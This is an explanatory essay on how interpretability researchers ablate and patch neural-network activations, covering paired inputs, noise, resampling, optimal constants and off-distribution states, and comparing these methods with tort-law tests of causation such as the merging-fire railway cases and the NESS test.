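Patching from a paired input lets the researcher choose which difference to test. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) use the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model completes with "Rome". The activations contain information about the landmark, the language, and the kind of fact the sentence states. If we patch in activations from "The Louvre is in", we find the components that deal with the landmark. If we use an Italian version of the prompt, we find the components that store the language. Zeroing a component could disrupt the answer for any of these reasons, and we couldn't tell which from the result.

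Pairing inputs is the closest counterpart to the court's treatment of the speeding driver, since the researcher changes only the landmark in the sentence. The replacement is also an activation that the component produces on an ordinary input. Pairing is one of the best choices for questions about what distinguishes two inputs.

Patching from a partner prompt isolates only what differs between the two prompts, so the choice of partner helps define the behaviour being studied. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of a model that completes "Angela Merkel is the leader of" with "Germany". If the partner is the same sentence about Joe Biden, patching can reveal components that distinguish Merkel from Biden. It will miss any component that establishes that the answer should be a country, because that is true of both sentences. A researcher who called the result "the circuit for naming a leader's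 country" would leave out part of the mechanism.

Heimersheim and Nanda list several prompts that could be paired with one that begins "John and Mary", later mentions John again, and should be completed with "Mary". If the second "John" becomes "Mary", the right answer changes to "John", and patching traces the information about which name is the answer. If the two opening names are also swapped, the answer stays in the same position, so patching traces which name it is but not where it appears. If the second "John" instead becomes "Alice", no name repeats, and patching traces components that respond to the repetition. Each set of results describes how the model completes names relative to a different alternative.

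Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) argue in *MIB*, a benchmark for comparing interpretability methods, that replacing a name in the partner with a random one changes the task from producing the right name to choosing it over a random name. Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026) use this effect in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, a study of multiple-choice questions. To separate the model's choice of an option from its later step of finding the letter for that option, they change the letter of the correct option in some partners and its content in others. One kind of partner could not isolate both steps.

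Suitable partners do not always exist. Patching usually works position by position, so the two sentences need to line up. In Li and Janson's example, adding "not" after "is" in "Paris is a city in the country of" shifts every later word by one place, so patching puts the activation for "a" where the one for "city" should be. They expect similar trouble with reordered sentences and misspelled words. Researchers studying grammar or mathematics across ordinary text may have no natural partner for most of their inputs.

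Researchers can also patch in either direction, inserting the partner's activation into the original run to see whether the behaviour breaks, or the original activation into the partner's run to see whether the behaviour returns. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score other models' answers, treats the first as a test of which components are necessary and the second as a test of which are sufficient. It suggests zero ablation when no pair is available.

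The direction of the replacement matters when components work together. Suppose a model gives an answer only if A and B both carry the right signal. Replacing either signal with the one from the partner's run breaks the answer. But if we start from the partner's run and restore only one signal, the other is still wrong and the model still doesn't give the answer. A researcher who tried only the second experiment might dismiss both components. In the film-review example the direction makes no difference, because moving from 6 to 4 lowers the margin by 2 and moving from 4 to 6 raises it by 2.

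### Adding noise

Researchers can disrupt an input with random noise, without designing a second input to pair with it. In the film-review example, adding noise to the component's activation of 6 leaves the average margin unchanged, because the noise raises the margin as often as it lowers it. The noise affects only how much the margin varies from run to run.

In the best-known procedure, researchers add noise much earlier and then test whether a component can undo the damage. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe three runs. The researcher first runs the model on a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and stores the activations. The second run adds heavy noise to the starting encodings of the words "Eiffel Tower", so the model becomes much less likely to answer "Paris". The third run keeps the noise but restores one component's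 stored activation. Zhang and Nanda measure how much of the logit difference comes back:

restored share = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

A share of 0 means that restoring the component recovered none of the difference, and 1 means that it recovered all of it. The experiment tests whether a component's original activation is enough to recover the answer. It doesn't test what happens when the component is missing.

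The right amount of noise is hard to choose. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that with slightly less noise than the original study used, the model can still find the right answer. Zhang and Nanda compared noise with swapping the key word for a similar one. On the name-completion task, noise made one early head appear to harm performance, although Wang and colleagues had good evidence that it helps. Zhang and Nanda suspect that the noise put the network into states it never normally enters and stopped the head from working as usual. They recommend swapping words instead, and the case for noise looks weak wherever a suitable replacement word is available.

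### Missing information and misleading information

Resample ablation is activation patching with the second input drawn at random, so it also avoids the need to design input pairs. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) traces the method's popularity to causal scrubbing, which tests an explanation of a model by exchanging activations between inputs that are equivalent under that explanation. Every replacement in resample ablation is a real activation, and across many draws the replacements vary as much as the originals do.

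On an enthusiastic film review, half the random draws come from other enthusiastic reviews and change nothing. The other half come from lukewarm reviews and lower the margin by 2. The average drop is 1, the same as for mean ablation, but unlike the mean, a random draw supplies an activation from the wrong kind of review half the time.

Li and Janson distinguish two ways an ablation can do harm. It can *delete* information that the model needed, or it can insert information that misleads the later layers, which they call *spoofing*. They illustrate the difference with a classifier that sees only two possible inputs and relies entirely on one component to tell them apart. If we removed the component's information and the classifier responded sensibly, it would give each label a probability of 50%, for a log loss of about 0.69. If we inserted the component's activation for the other input, the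 classifier would become certain of the wrong label, and the log loss would be infinite.

Spoofing can make the model treat one input as if it were another. It can also give later layers information that contradicts what they receive from other components, creating a combination that never occurred in training.

The damage from resampling can depend heavily on how much the task's sentences differ from one another, as Li and Janson's comparison of two tasks shows. In one task, GPT-2 small has to complete sentences such as "The conflict started in 1812 and ended in 18" with a later year. All the sentences share one template, so a randomly drawn sentence differs from the original in only a few places, and resampling does relatively little damage. In the other task, the model has to complete a sentence with a name, and the sentences come from several templates. Resampling can then put information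 about a different word at almost every position, which does much more damage. A researcher could easily mistake the greater damage for evidence that the ablated components matter more to name completion.

### The optimal constant

Li and Janson replace the activation with the constant that does the least damage to the model's performance. They ask how well the model could have performed without the component's information about the input. If two replacements reveal nothing about the input and one does more damage, the extra damage cannot come from the missing information, because both remove all of it. They therefore measure the component's importance by the smallest damage.

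More formally, let M(x) be the model's normal output, M(x; a) its output when the component's activation is fixed at a, and L a measure of how far apart two outputs are. The optimal constant a* is the value of a that minimises

g(a) = E[L(M(X; a), M(X))]

In practice, Li and Janson start from the component's average and adjust it step by step in whichever direction reduces g. They call the average loss under an ablation the *gap*.

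The paper proves that no total ablation has a smaller gap than g(a*), the lowest value that g can take. If a total ablation uses a fixed value a, its gap is g(a), which is at least g(a*). If it draws the value at random, the draw does not depend on the input, so the gap is the average of g over the values drawn. An average cannot be lower than its lowest term, so this gap is also at least g(a*).

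For the film-review component, suppose we measure the loss as the squared change in the margin. Then g(a) is the average of (6 − a)² and (4 − a)², which equals 1 + (a − 5)². It is smallest at a = 5, where the gap is 1. Using zero gives a gap of 26, and using random draws gives 2. The optimal constant here is the mean. Li and Janson show that this holds when the loss is a squared difference and the rest of the network responds linearly to the activation. In the variation where a later component computes the distance from 5, both 6 and 4 are optimal constants. The gap is then zero, which is correct because the model doesn't use the information.

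The proof does not apply to partial ablations. Adding noise with a variance of 0.25 produces a gap of only 0.25, because it leaves most of the information in place. Replacing each review's activation with one from a review of the other kind produces a gap of 4, but pairing the reviews differently could produce a smaller gap than the optimal constant does. If we paired each enthusiastic review with another enthusiastic one, the gap would be zero.

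Li and Janson tested six methods on the 144 attention heads and 12 MLPs of GPT-2 small, using the name-completion task. They measured the gap by how much the model's next-word probabilities changed. The table gives each method's average gap and, for the median component, the optimal gap as a share of that method's gap. It also shows how closely each method's ranking of components matched the ranking from paired inputs, where 1 is a perfect match.

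| Method | Average gap | Optimal gap as a share of this gap (median) | Rank correlation with paired inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Resample | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean over paired inputs | 0.0412 | 31.7% | 0.833 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Paired input | 0.0296 | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |

By Li and Janson's reasoning, spoofing accounted for about two-thirds of the mean-ablation gap for the median component and almost nine-tenths of the zero-ablation gap. These are large errors if the aim is to measure missing information. But "spoofing" is an odd name for some of this damage. When we zero a head that always adds 100, the later layers lose a constant they depended on, and it is not obvious that they have received misleading information. The figures support only the weaker claim that most of the damage was avoidable.

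Of the methods compared, optimal ablation agreed most closely with paired inputs on which components mattered. The two agreed less closely on how much each component mattered. The median ratio between their gaps was 88.9%, but the average gap was more than eight times as large with paired inputs, so some components must have had far larger gaps with paired inputs than with optimal ablation.

Li and Janson also tried an optimal constant in place of noise in the "Eiffel Tower" type of experiment, using a larger model, GPT-2 XL. The constant separated important layers from unimportant ones much more sharply. Restoring one group of five attention layers recovered 42.6% of the lost probability of the right answer with the constant, whereas no group recovered more than 20.2% with noise. Groups centred on the middle layers, which seemed unimportant, recovered an average of 1.7% with the constant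 and 7.0% with noise.

The main weakness of an optimal constant is that it can contain information about the task, though not about the individual input. If we study only enthusiastic reviews, the optimal constant for our component is 6, the gap is zero, and the component looks irrelevant. Li and Janson fit their constants on the name-completion sentences themselves, all of which repeat a name. The constant for a head that signals the repetition could therefore include that signal. Wang and colleagues averaged over other sentences to avoid this problem. Such signals in the constants may explain some of the very small optimal gaps.

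Li and Janson acknowledge other limits. If every activation a component can produce strongly suggests some particular input, no constant is neutral. Fitting a constant might also trigger a mechanism the model does not normally use, though they think this unlikely for complex tasks. They also do not claim to have proved that their measure of importance is the only correct one. Choosing the least damaging replacement resembles the contract-law rule that assumes the least performance the contract allowed, since both pick the permitted alternative that makes the measured loss smallest. This is a sensible way to avoid exaggerating a component's importance, but a researcher worried about overlooking a component might prefer a method that errs towards overstating importance.

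### The benchmark's test of optimal ablation

Mueller and colleagues used their benchmark to test whether optimal ablation helps find circuits. They estimated the effect of replacing each connection's activation with a mean, an optimal constant or an activation from a paired input, and kept the connections with the highest estimated effects. They graded how closely circuits of various sizes reproduced the full model's behaviour, with 0 as the best score. For name completion in GPT-2 small, circuits found with paired inputs scored 0.03, those found with the mean scored 0.29 and those found with the optimal constant scored 0.30. Random circuits scored 0.75.

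The optimal constant did better elsewhere but never beat paired inputs on these scores. On multiple-choice questions in Qwen-2.5, a small open-weight model, paired inputs scored 0.07, the optimal constant 0.11 and the mean 0.21. Overall, Mueller and colleagues concluded that circuits found with paired inputs were better and that the other two methods scored about the same.

The way the methods were compared weakens this evidence against optimal ablation. Mueller and colleagues graded each circuit by replacing everything outside it with activations from paired inputs. This gave an obvious advantage to a search that used the same replacement, which they say is partly why they expected it to win. They also fitted the optimal constants in advance to save computing time, whereas Li and Janson fit the constants and choose the circuit together. A constant that works well when a single component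 is ablated may work badly when most of the network is ablated.

The benchmark also includes a model that Mueller and colleagues trained to contain a known circuit, so that they could check the answers directly. On this model, the same search scored 0.78 with the mean, 0.77 with the optimal constant and 0.73 with paired inputs, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. This ranking reversed the earlier one, though the differences were small. A more elaborate search using paired inputs scored 0.81.

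## Replacement activations the network never produces

Replacing an activation with zero, an average or a fitted constant may put the network into a state that no ordinary input produces. Researchers call such a state *off-distribution*. The film-review component was a simple case, because it outputs 6 or 4 but never their average of 5. The problem is easier to miss with two neurons, because each neuron's replacement value can look ordinary on its own.

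Suppose two neurons together encode the month. Their activations lie on a circle of radius 1, with January at (1, 0), April at (0, 1), July at (−1, 0), October at (0, −1) and the other months spaced evenly between them. The average over the year is (0, 0), the centre of the circle. Each neuron outputs zero for two months, but they never both output zero for the same month.

Mean ablation sets both neurons to zero, which removes the month as intended. But suppose a later part of the network responds only when both neurons are close to zero. That part is inactive in every ordinary run, and the ablation activates it. The measured effect then combines the loss of the month with a response to activations that no month produces, and the output alone doesn't show how much is due to each. Replacing both activations with those from another month avoids the problem.

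*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) preferred averages and resampled activations over zeros and noise, partly because the first two keep the model closer to its usual activations. That may be true in general, but an average can be fairly close to the usual activations and still fall in a gap between them.

Real models contain circles like this. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, studied how Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight language model, answers questions like "What day is four days after Monday?". The activations for the seven days form a loop in calendar order. Wurgaft and colleagues moved the activation from one day to another, either around the loop or in a straight line across the empty middle. The model's answer passed through the days in order on the curved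 route, but on the straight route probability jumped between days that are not neighbours. Over four such tasks, on days, months, letters and ages, the straight route took the model's outputs about 2.8 times as far from its ordinary ones as the curved route did. Near the midpoint of the straight route, unrelated words together sometimes had more probability than any single answer of the right kind. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) also found that straight-line changes pushed a model's predictions away from the intended distribution.

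### Mixing two ordinary states

Replacement values taken from real inputs can still create activations the network never produces. If we patch only the first neuron in a run about April, using its value from January, we get (1, 1). Each value is ordinary on its own, but the point is about 1.41 from the centre, well outside the circle.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* that patching between natural states can produce a state outside the natural set for almost any shape of that set. A set is safe if patching any coordinates from one member into another always gives a member of the set. A safe set must contain every combination of the values its coordinates take separately, because we can build any such combination without leaving the set. We start from a member with the desired first value, patch in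 the desired second value from a member that has it, and continue through the coordinates. If a safe set is also convex, it must be a box with sides parallel to the axes.

The theorem shows that some patches will leave the natural set, but not how many or how far. Grant and colleagues also tested three popular methods on Llama-based models and found that all of them shifted the activations away from their natural distribution. They add that this shift alone does not make the methods' conclusions wrong.

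The same argument applies if each "coordinate" is the whole output of an attention head. Two heads in the same layer may both carry the month. If we patch one of them from an input with a different month, its new output is natural on its own, but the later layers receive two different months.

Tort law's rule that a court changes only the wrongful aspect of the conduct would not prevent this. When a court imagines the speeding driver at 30 mph, it lets the consequences follow, so his speedometer also shows 30. A patched network likewise recomputes everything downstream of the patch, but it doesn't update the second head, which is not downstream of the first. Changing as little as possible therefore makes the state unnatural. Courts have less trouble with this because they usually imagine a case that could happen, such as a car travelling at 30 mph.

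### Harmless and harmful departures

Grant and colleagues call a departure from the natural states harmless if it has no effect on the rest of the network. Suppose the next step multiplies the state h by a matrix W, and the departure is v. If Wv = 0, then W(h + v) = Wh, and nothing later changes. A harmful departure, which they call "pernicious", activates a *hidden pathway*, a part of the network that is inactive on ordinary inputs but affects the output once an intervention activates it.

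In their worked example, a small network receives four numbers and outputs "A" if at least one of three units is active. The third unit adds the first two numbers and subtracts the last two, and it outputs zero if the result is negative. Ordinary A inputs are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and ordinary B inputs are (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). The third unit outputs zero on all four of these inputs.

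A researcher adds the difference between the two class averages, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to turn a B into an A. The input (0, 0, 1, 0) becomes (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The third unit now outputs 0.5 and the network classifies the input as A, while the two units that recognise real A inputs stay inactive. The researcher gets the predicted answer but learns nothing about how the network recognises an A. Adding the same difference to the other B input activates one of the units that recognise real A inputs, so the same method can produce the predicted answer for the wrong reason on one input and for an acceptable reason on another.

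Grant and colleagues suggest checking such a result by moving the altered state to the nearest mixture of real A states. Here that gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), and the network no longer answers "A". They take this as confirmation that the departure produced the effect. But (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) is the average of the two A inputs, and the network doesn't classify that as an A either. A mixture of natural states can be unnatural, like the centre of the circle, so the check would also reject the B input that activated an ordinary unit.

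A departure can also have no visible effect until the context changes. In an extended version of the example, the altered network answers "A" until a separate context signal exceeds 0.75, when it switches to a third answer, "C". In ordinary runs, the network never answers "C" when the signal is below 1. Ruling out such hidden effects would require testing every context, which is not feasible.

A small edit can activate a hidden pathway. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes how patching a single direction can do this. Suppose that one neuron varies with the input but has no effect on later layers, and that a second neuron would affect them but always outputs 0. The pair is at (−1, 0) on the original input and at (1, 0) on the partner input. Patching both neurons has no effect on later layers. But if we patch only along the diagonal direction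 (1, 1), each neuron moves by 1 and the pair lands at (0, 1), which activates the second neuron for the first time. This edit has a length of about 1.41, less than the distance of 2 between the pair's values on the two inputs.

*Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) points out that such an edit can activate a dormant pathway "without leaving the scale of natural states". It also reports that in Makelov and colleagues' name-completion experiments, patching a single direction in an MLP reduced the logit difference by 46.7%, while patching the whole MLP increased it by 8%. The single direction was therefore not simply capturing part of what the MLP normally does.

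Makelov and colleagues were unsure whether "illusion" was always the right word, since it isn't clear that explanations in terms of whole components should take precedence over explanations in terms of directions. According to *Whose Effect Is It?*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argued in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that such effects can still be meaningful. They also disputed how often the problem arises in practice, which is hard to settle when nobody knows which interventions in a real network succeeded for the right reason.

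### Pathways planted on purpose

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, got around this by planting hidden pathways themselves in four models, GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. One task was to choose "are" or "is" after phrases like "The keys near the cabinet", and the other was to choose "he" or "she" after phrases like "The king from Paris said that". In each test configuration, they added 24 units, each with a threshold just above the highest value that any of the task's prompts produced. The units stayed inactive on every prompt, so the models behaved exactly as before.

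Liu and Chen then ran 1,405,500 interventions, across 928 configurations, to try to change the model's answer to that of a partner prompt. They repeated each successful intervention with the planted units switched off. If the answer flipped back, the intervention had succeeded through the wrong mechanism.

Liu and Chen tested whether these cases can be detected by how far the altered activation is from natural ones. They measured its distance to the nearest natural activation and to a flat surface fitted through nearby ones (local PCA). They scored each measure by its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen wrong-mechanism success above a randomly chosen genuine one. A perfect detector scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. On the gender task, both distances did worse than guessing in every model, scoring between 0.21 and 0.46.

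A score below 0.5 means the wrong-mechanism successes tended to be closer to natural activations than the genuine ones. Liu and Chen suggest that the planted pathways let small, typical-looking changes switch the decision, while genuine successes often needed larger changes. Reversing the measure would not make it reliable, because on the verb task it was near chance in both Pythia models. When failed attempts were included, the distances could be used to identify pathway-driven interventions better than chance, but researchers draw their conclusions from the successes.

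These results cast doubt on some checks already in use. The *reward-lens* software flags a patch as harmful if it has a large effect and lies far from natural activations in Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how much activations usually vary in each direction. Liu and Chen did not test that exact rule, but successful interventions already have large effects, so among them the rule depends mostly on distance. In their tests, the scores for Mahalanobis distance ranged from 0.28 to 0.82.

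*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that its altered activations were about the same length as the originals and pointed in almost the same direction (cosine similarity above 0.99). That makes general disruption less likely, but doesn't rule out a hidden pathway. The paper's comparison of two neighbouring positions in the text is better evidence. The activations were equally close to the originals at both positions, but patching recovered 24.3% of the model's stated confidence at one and none at the other.

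### Looking downstream

Liu and Chen propose looking at what the rest of the network does after the intervention. They first record the range of each later MLP neuron over natural runs that give the same answer. They then repeat the intervention while keeping every later neuron within its range, and measure how much of the logit difference disappears:

HPC = (margin lost when neurons stay in range) / (typical natural margin)

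Hidden-Pathway Contribution (HPC) counts a gain as zero. If the decision does not change, it did not depend on unusual activity in any single neuron. The test can be run without knowing where a hidden pathway might be.

The case is harder when every neuron stays within its usual range and only the combination is unusual. Liu and Chen built such pathways by spreading a signal over 128 existing neurons and capping each at its natural limits. To detect these pathways, they tried a second version of the test, which first moves the later activity onto a surface fitted through similar natural activity. The table gives the range of AUROC scores across the four models and two tasks.

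| Planted pathway | Nearest-neighbour distance | Keeping neurons in range | Fitting to natural activity first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some neurons leave their usual range | 0.21–0.62 | 0.82–1.00 | 0.82–0.99 |
| Only the combination is unusual | 0.20–0.54 | 0.39–0.94 | 0.48–0.90 |

The bottom row is more informative than the top row, whose high scores come from pathways that Liu and Chen designed to be visible to this kind of test and describe as a sanity check. The second version scored 0.73 to 0.85 in the Pythia models and on Qwen's verb task, but only 0.57 on the gender task in GPT-2 and 0.48 in Qwen. Neither version is reliable enough to certify an intervention as safe.

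Replacement activations the network never produces are a particular problem for methods that search for a successful intervention. Distributed alignment search (DAS) uses gradient descent to find a direction along which swapping activations produces the predicted answer. When Liu and Chen ran it on the gender task with the more visible planted pathways in place, 81–100% of its successes relied mainly on those pathways. On GPT-2, penalising unusual downstream activity during the search cut this share from nearly 100% to under 5%, while the success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. But when they barred the search from the directions that carry the genuine signal, the penalty only reduced the number of false successes, and almost all of those that remained still used the planted pathways.

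### The same test on unmodified models

Planting a pathway shows only that a method can go wrong, so Liu and Chen applied the range test to the original models to see how often this happens. They counted a success as suspicious if it lost more than one typical natural margin. For whole-activation patches, mean differences and ordinary DAS, at most 0.8% of successes were suspicious in any model or task. In Pythia-6.9B, even a search that excluded the most important direction produced 2,232 successes, none of them suspicious.

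Qwen2.5-7B was the exception. When Liu and Chen barred the search from one or four of the main directions, about 30% of its successes on the verb task were suspicious (49 of 154 and 47 of 155), as were 12–14% on the gender task. All the suspicious successes involved the last token of the prompt. They relied on neurons that the model normally uses, but pushed them beyond their usual range. Liu and Chen call these cases candidates, because nobody knows the true mechanism and the later layers may react to the restriction itself.

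The low rates are reassuring about hidden pathways that push individual neurons out of their range. On planted pathways, the same criterion caught 80–94% of wrong-mechanism successes of this kind. It caught at most 2.6% when only the combination of activations was unusual, so a low count in an unmodified model is almost no evidence about unusual combinations. Liu and Chen also did not test zero ablation or mean ablation of individual heads, which may disturb a network in other ways.

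### What a set of patches can rule out

Using only natural states also has a drawback, because some explanations differ only in what they predict for states the network never produces. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, use the states an experiment reaches to work out which explanations it can distinguish, before looking at the outputs.

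Suppose head A feeds head B, and B's output b always equals A's output a unless we patch B. Both outputs are 0 on the original input. One hypothesis is that the logit difference is a + b, and another is that it is a + b + a(b − a). If we patch A to 2, B follows and both hypotheses predict 4. If we patch B to 1, A stays at 0 and both predict 1. Patching one head at a time cannot distinguish the hypotheses, because the extra term is zero whenever a = 0 or b = a. If we patch both heads, setting A to 2 and B to 0, the first hypothesis predicts 2 and the second predicts −2.

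Kadu and colleagues calculated how much patching one head at a time can miss when B's output follows A's along a straight line, as it does here. If the candidate explanations are cubic polynomials, this method misses 30.0% of the dimensions of the space of explanations with two heads and 71.4% with five.

Real activations scatter around any such line, so patching one site at a time can still reveal some differences between explanations. In 185 runs on GPT-2 small and two Qwen models, it could in principle distinguish every pair of cubic explanations, but the evidence was often weak. In 171 of those runs, the kind of term that separates the two hypotheses above had a mean square more than ten times larger when Kadu and colleagues patched both sites together.

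They also propose measuring directly whether B's effect stays the same after A changes. Let Y(u, v) be the logit difference when A is set to u and B to v, with 0 standing for the original output. The test is

T(u, v) = Y(u, v) − Y(u, 0) − Y(0, v) + Y(0, 0)

If B's effect does not depend on A, T is zero. In the example, T(2, 1) is 0 under the first hypothesis and 2 under the second.

Kadu and colleagues tried this on two groups of heads in the name-completion circuit, one that copies the right name to the output and an earlier one that steers the copying away from the repeated name. In a typical run, the root mean square of T over the states tested was 2.62% of the copying head's usual effect, though the largest value for a single state was typically 17.4%. A preregistered replication on 24 new prompts met its criteria for a small T in all eight sentence templates. Kadu and colleagues still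 call the result exploratory because a planned comparison with other heads was inconclusive. The test also fixes the copying head's output, so it cannot show whether the earlier head changes that output.

Patching can therefore show how the output behaves in the states the experiment reached, and rule out explanations that don't match that behaviour. Extending the conclusion to other states requires a further assumption. In the example, holding B at 0 while A is at 2 creates a combination that B never produces on its own. Excluding every unnatural state would discard the evidence that separates the hypotheses, but using this one requires considering whether a hidden pathway affected the result.

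### Training the model to expect the intervention

Developers could avoid this dilemma by training the model on the altered states. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) sets two conditions for a faithful attribution, agreement and validity. Agreement means that the attribution predicts the effects of interventions. Validity means that the interventions belong to a "training-supported intervention family", so developers must have trained the model on the altered states or explicitly adapted its training to them.

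Madsen and colleagues' model, Steerling-8B, is trained to fill in words that have been replaced with a mask. To measure how much an input word matters, they replace it with the mask and see how the output changes. Masked words appear throughout training, so the altered input resembles what the model was trained on. This is the argument for dropout, applied to input words instead of activations.

For changes inside the model, they set a weaker requirement, that an edit to a concept stay within the range of values observed for it. The other results in this section suggest that this isn't enough. Keeping each value within its own range still allows every combination in the box formed by those ranges, and Grant and colleagues' theorem explains why natural states rarely fill such a box. In Liu and Chen's hardest pathways, every neuron was in range and only the combination was unusual.

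Read strictly, the validity condition would disqualify nearly all the experiments described so far, because nobody trained GPT-2 small to handle a missing attention head or an activation taken from another sentence. It also doesn't select a single baseline, since developers could train a model to handle several replacements that give different answers. The condition is most useful as a reason to trust interventions that meet it, but those that fail it may still be informative, depending on the claim.

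### When the unnatural state is the one of interest

Once an engineer has deleted a head, the network is in the altered state on every input, so it no longer matters that the original network was never in that state. If the deletion switches on a hidden pathway, the engineer needs to know. The same is true of someone testing how much damage a network can survive. For both purposes, correcting the replacement activations to look natural would give the wrong answer.

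Grant and colleagues, like Liu and Chen, accept that whether an unnatural state is harmful depends on the claim it is used to support. Such a state can support the claim that an intervention controls a behaviour, but it is much weaker evidence that the network ordinarily produces the behaviour in the same way. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) similarly distinguishes manipulating a network successfully from correctly explaining its unmodified computation.

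Steering changes a model's behaviour by adding a fixed direction to its activations. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) steered one model to put verbs into the past tense and another to translate English into Spanish. The directions that worked were 77 and 26 times as long, respectively, as the typical natural difference in activations between a run that performed the task and one that did not. They had little effect when shrunk to natural size. Their success at the larger size is evidence that steering works, but not that it recreates the state the model uses when it performs the task by itself.

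Shih and colleagues also found an edit that supports the stronger claim. They trained a model to track a state through a series of moves and write it down after each one. Then they altered the model's internal representation of one written state without changing the text. Under two sets of rules, the model applied the next move to the altered state in 80% and 91% of the cases where this would change the result, compared with about 2% for random edits of the same kind. When they changed the next move, the model's answer changed to match, which would not have happened if the edit had merely pushed the model towards a particular answer.

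## Two causes that would each have been enough

A researcher can choose a natural replacement value for a component and still wrongly conclude that the component played no part in an answer. This happens when two components each supply enough to produce the answer alone, so changing only one of them makes no difference. Causes that operate together in this way are called *duplicative*. American courts dealt with them in lawsuits over fires that railway engines had started.

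### The merging fires

In *Anderson v Minneapolis, St Paul & Sault Ste Marie Railway Co*, a Minnesota case from 1920, sparks from an engine started a fire that merged with another fire of unknown origin, and the merged fire burned the plaintiff's property. As Kohn explains in *COVID-19 and the Problem of Multiple Sufficient Causes*, the other fire would have done all the damage by itself. The property would have burned even if the railway had been careful, so its negligence fails the but-for test. The court still treated the railway as a cause.

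Suppose a second careless railway had started the other fire. Neither company could have prevented the loss by being careful on its own, so under the but-for test neither caused it. Yet the property would have survived if both had been careful.

The Wisconsin Supreme Court faced similar facts seven years later in *Kingston v. Chicago & Nw. Ry. Co*. A locomotive had started one fire, nobody knew who had started the other, and the two met 940 feet north of the plaintiff's property. Justice Owen (1927) found that either fire alone would have destroyed the property, and held the railway liable for the whole loss. He reasoned that if each wrongdoer could use the other's wrong as a defence, both would escape liability and the innocent owner would bear the loss.

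An earlier Wisconsin decision had excused a railway on nearly the same facts, because nobody had identified the source of the other fire. Owen quotes a treatise that compared this to two people separately shooting the same victim, each fatally wounding him. The treatise called it "childish casuistry" to debate which of them was innocent because the other was guilty.

However, Owen did not criticise the rule that excuses a wrongdoer whose fire merges with a natural one, such as one started by lightning. He also thought that a raging forest fire might swallow up a small fire so completely that only the forest fire would count as the cause. But the railway had to prove such facts, and it had not tried to show that the other fire was natural. That fire was small and had burned for only a day, and Owen thought it "morally certain" that a person had set it.

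The exception for lightning is hard to defend as a view about causation, because the railway's fire burns a house in the same way whatever started the other fire. The exception makes more sense as a view about who should pay. The owner is worse off because of wrongdoing if two careless railways burned his house, but not if lightning would have destroyed it anyway. Wright (2001), in *Once More into the Bramble Bush*, separates the two questions, treating the wrongful fire as a cause in both cases and then asking whether the railway should be liable.

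American law has not fully settled the second question. Sebok (2024), in *Damages*, reports that the current Restatement treats the wrongful fire as a cause even if the other fire was innocent, but leaves open what the wrongdoer must pay. A later part was meant to deal with payment, but the draft Sebok discusses took no position on an innocent fire burning at the same time. Its drafters thought the principles behind their other rules supported opposite answers.

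Whether an innocent second cause is a complete defence could matter outside railway cases. Kohn imagines a woman who catches COVID-19 at lunch with two infected colleagues, only one of whom knew that she was infected. Exposure to either colleague was probably enough to infect the woman. Her estate could succeed against the colleague who knew under *Anderson*, but not if the innocent second cause were a complete defence.

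### From substantial factors to sufficient sets

The plaintiff in *Anderson* had to prove only that the railway's fire was "a material or substantial factor" in the damage. Courts widely adopted this wording, which gives the right result for merging fires. But as Wright points out, it gives a jury no way to work out whether something was a factor at all. It also mixes that factual question with the question of how far liability should extend.

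Section 432(2) of the second Restatement was meant to be more definite. It applied when two forces were "actively operating" and each was sufficient to cause the harm. Wright objects that causes need not be active. In his example, a sound chain holds 200 pounds. Bob lets a link rust, so the chain holds only 150, and Carol then hangs 220 pounds on it. The chain breaks at the rusty link. Without the rust, Carol's load would still have broken it. If she had hung only the permitted 200 pounds, the chain would still have broken because of the rust. Both wrongs contributed, but section 432(2) would not apply because rust is not an active force.

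Section 27 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts* replaced this rule. Under it, each act counts as a factual cause if, without the others, it would have caused the same harm "at the same time". Both railways in our example meet this test. The section doesn't mention active forces or substantial factors.

Wright prefers a more general test, which he developed from work by the legal philosophers H.L.A. Hart and Tony Honoré. A condition is a cause if it was a necessary element of a set of actual conditions that was sufficient for the result. The initials of "necessary element of a sufficient set" give the *NESS test* its name. For the railway's fire, it works as follows:

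1. List the conditions that were actually present, including both fires, oxygen, dry fuel along the route, the absence of heavy rain, and a house still standing when the flames arrived.
2. Select a set that includes the railway's fire but leaves out the other fire.
3. Ask whether that set was enough to burn down the house. It was.
4. Take the railway's fire out of the set. What remains is oxygen, fuel, dry weather and a house, which is not enough.

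The railway's fire is therefore a cause, and the same steps show that the other fire is too. If the person who started one of them was wearing a pink ribbon, we could add the ribbon to the set, but it would fail the last step because the set would still be sufficient without it.

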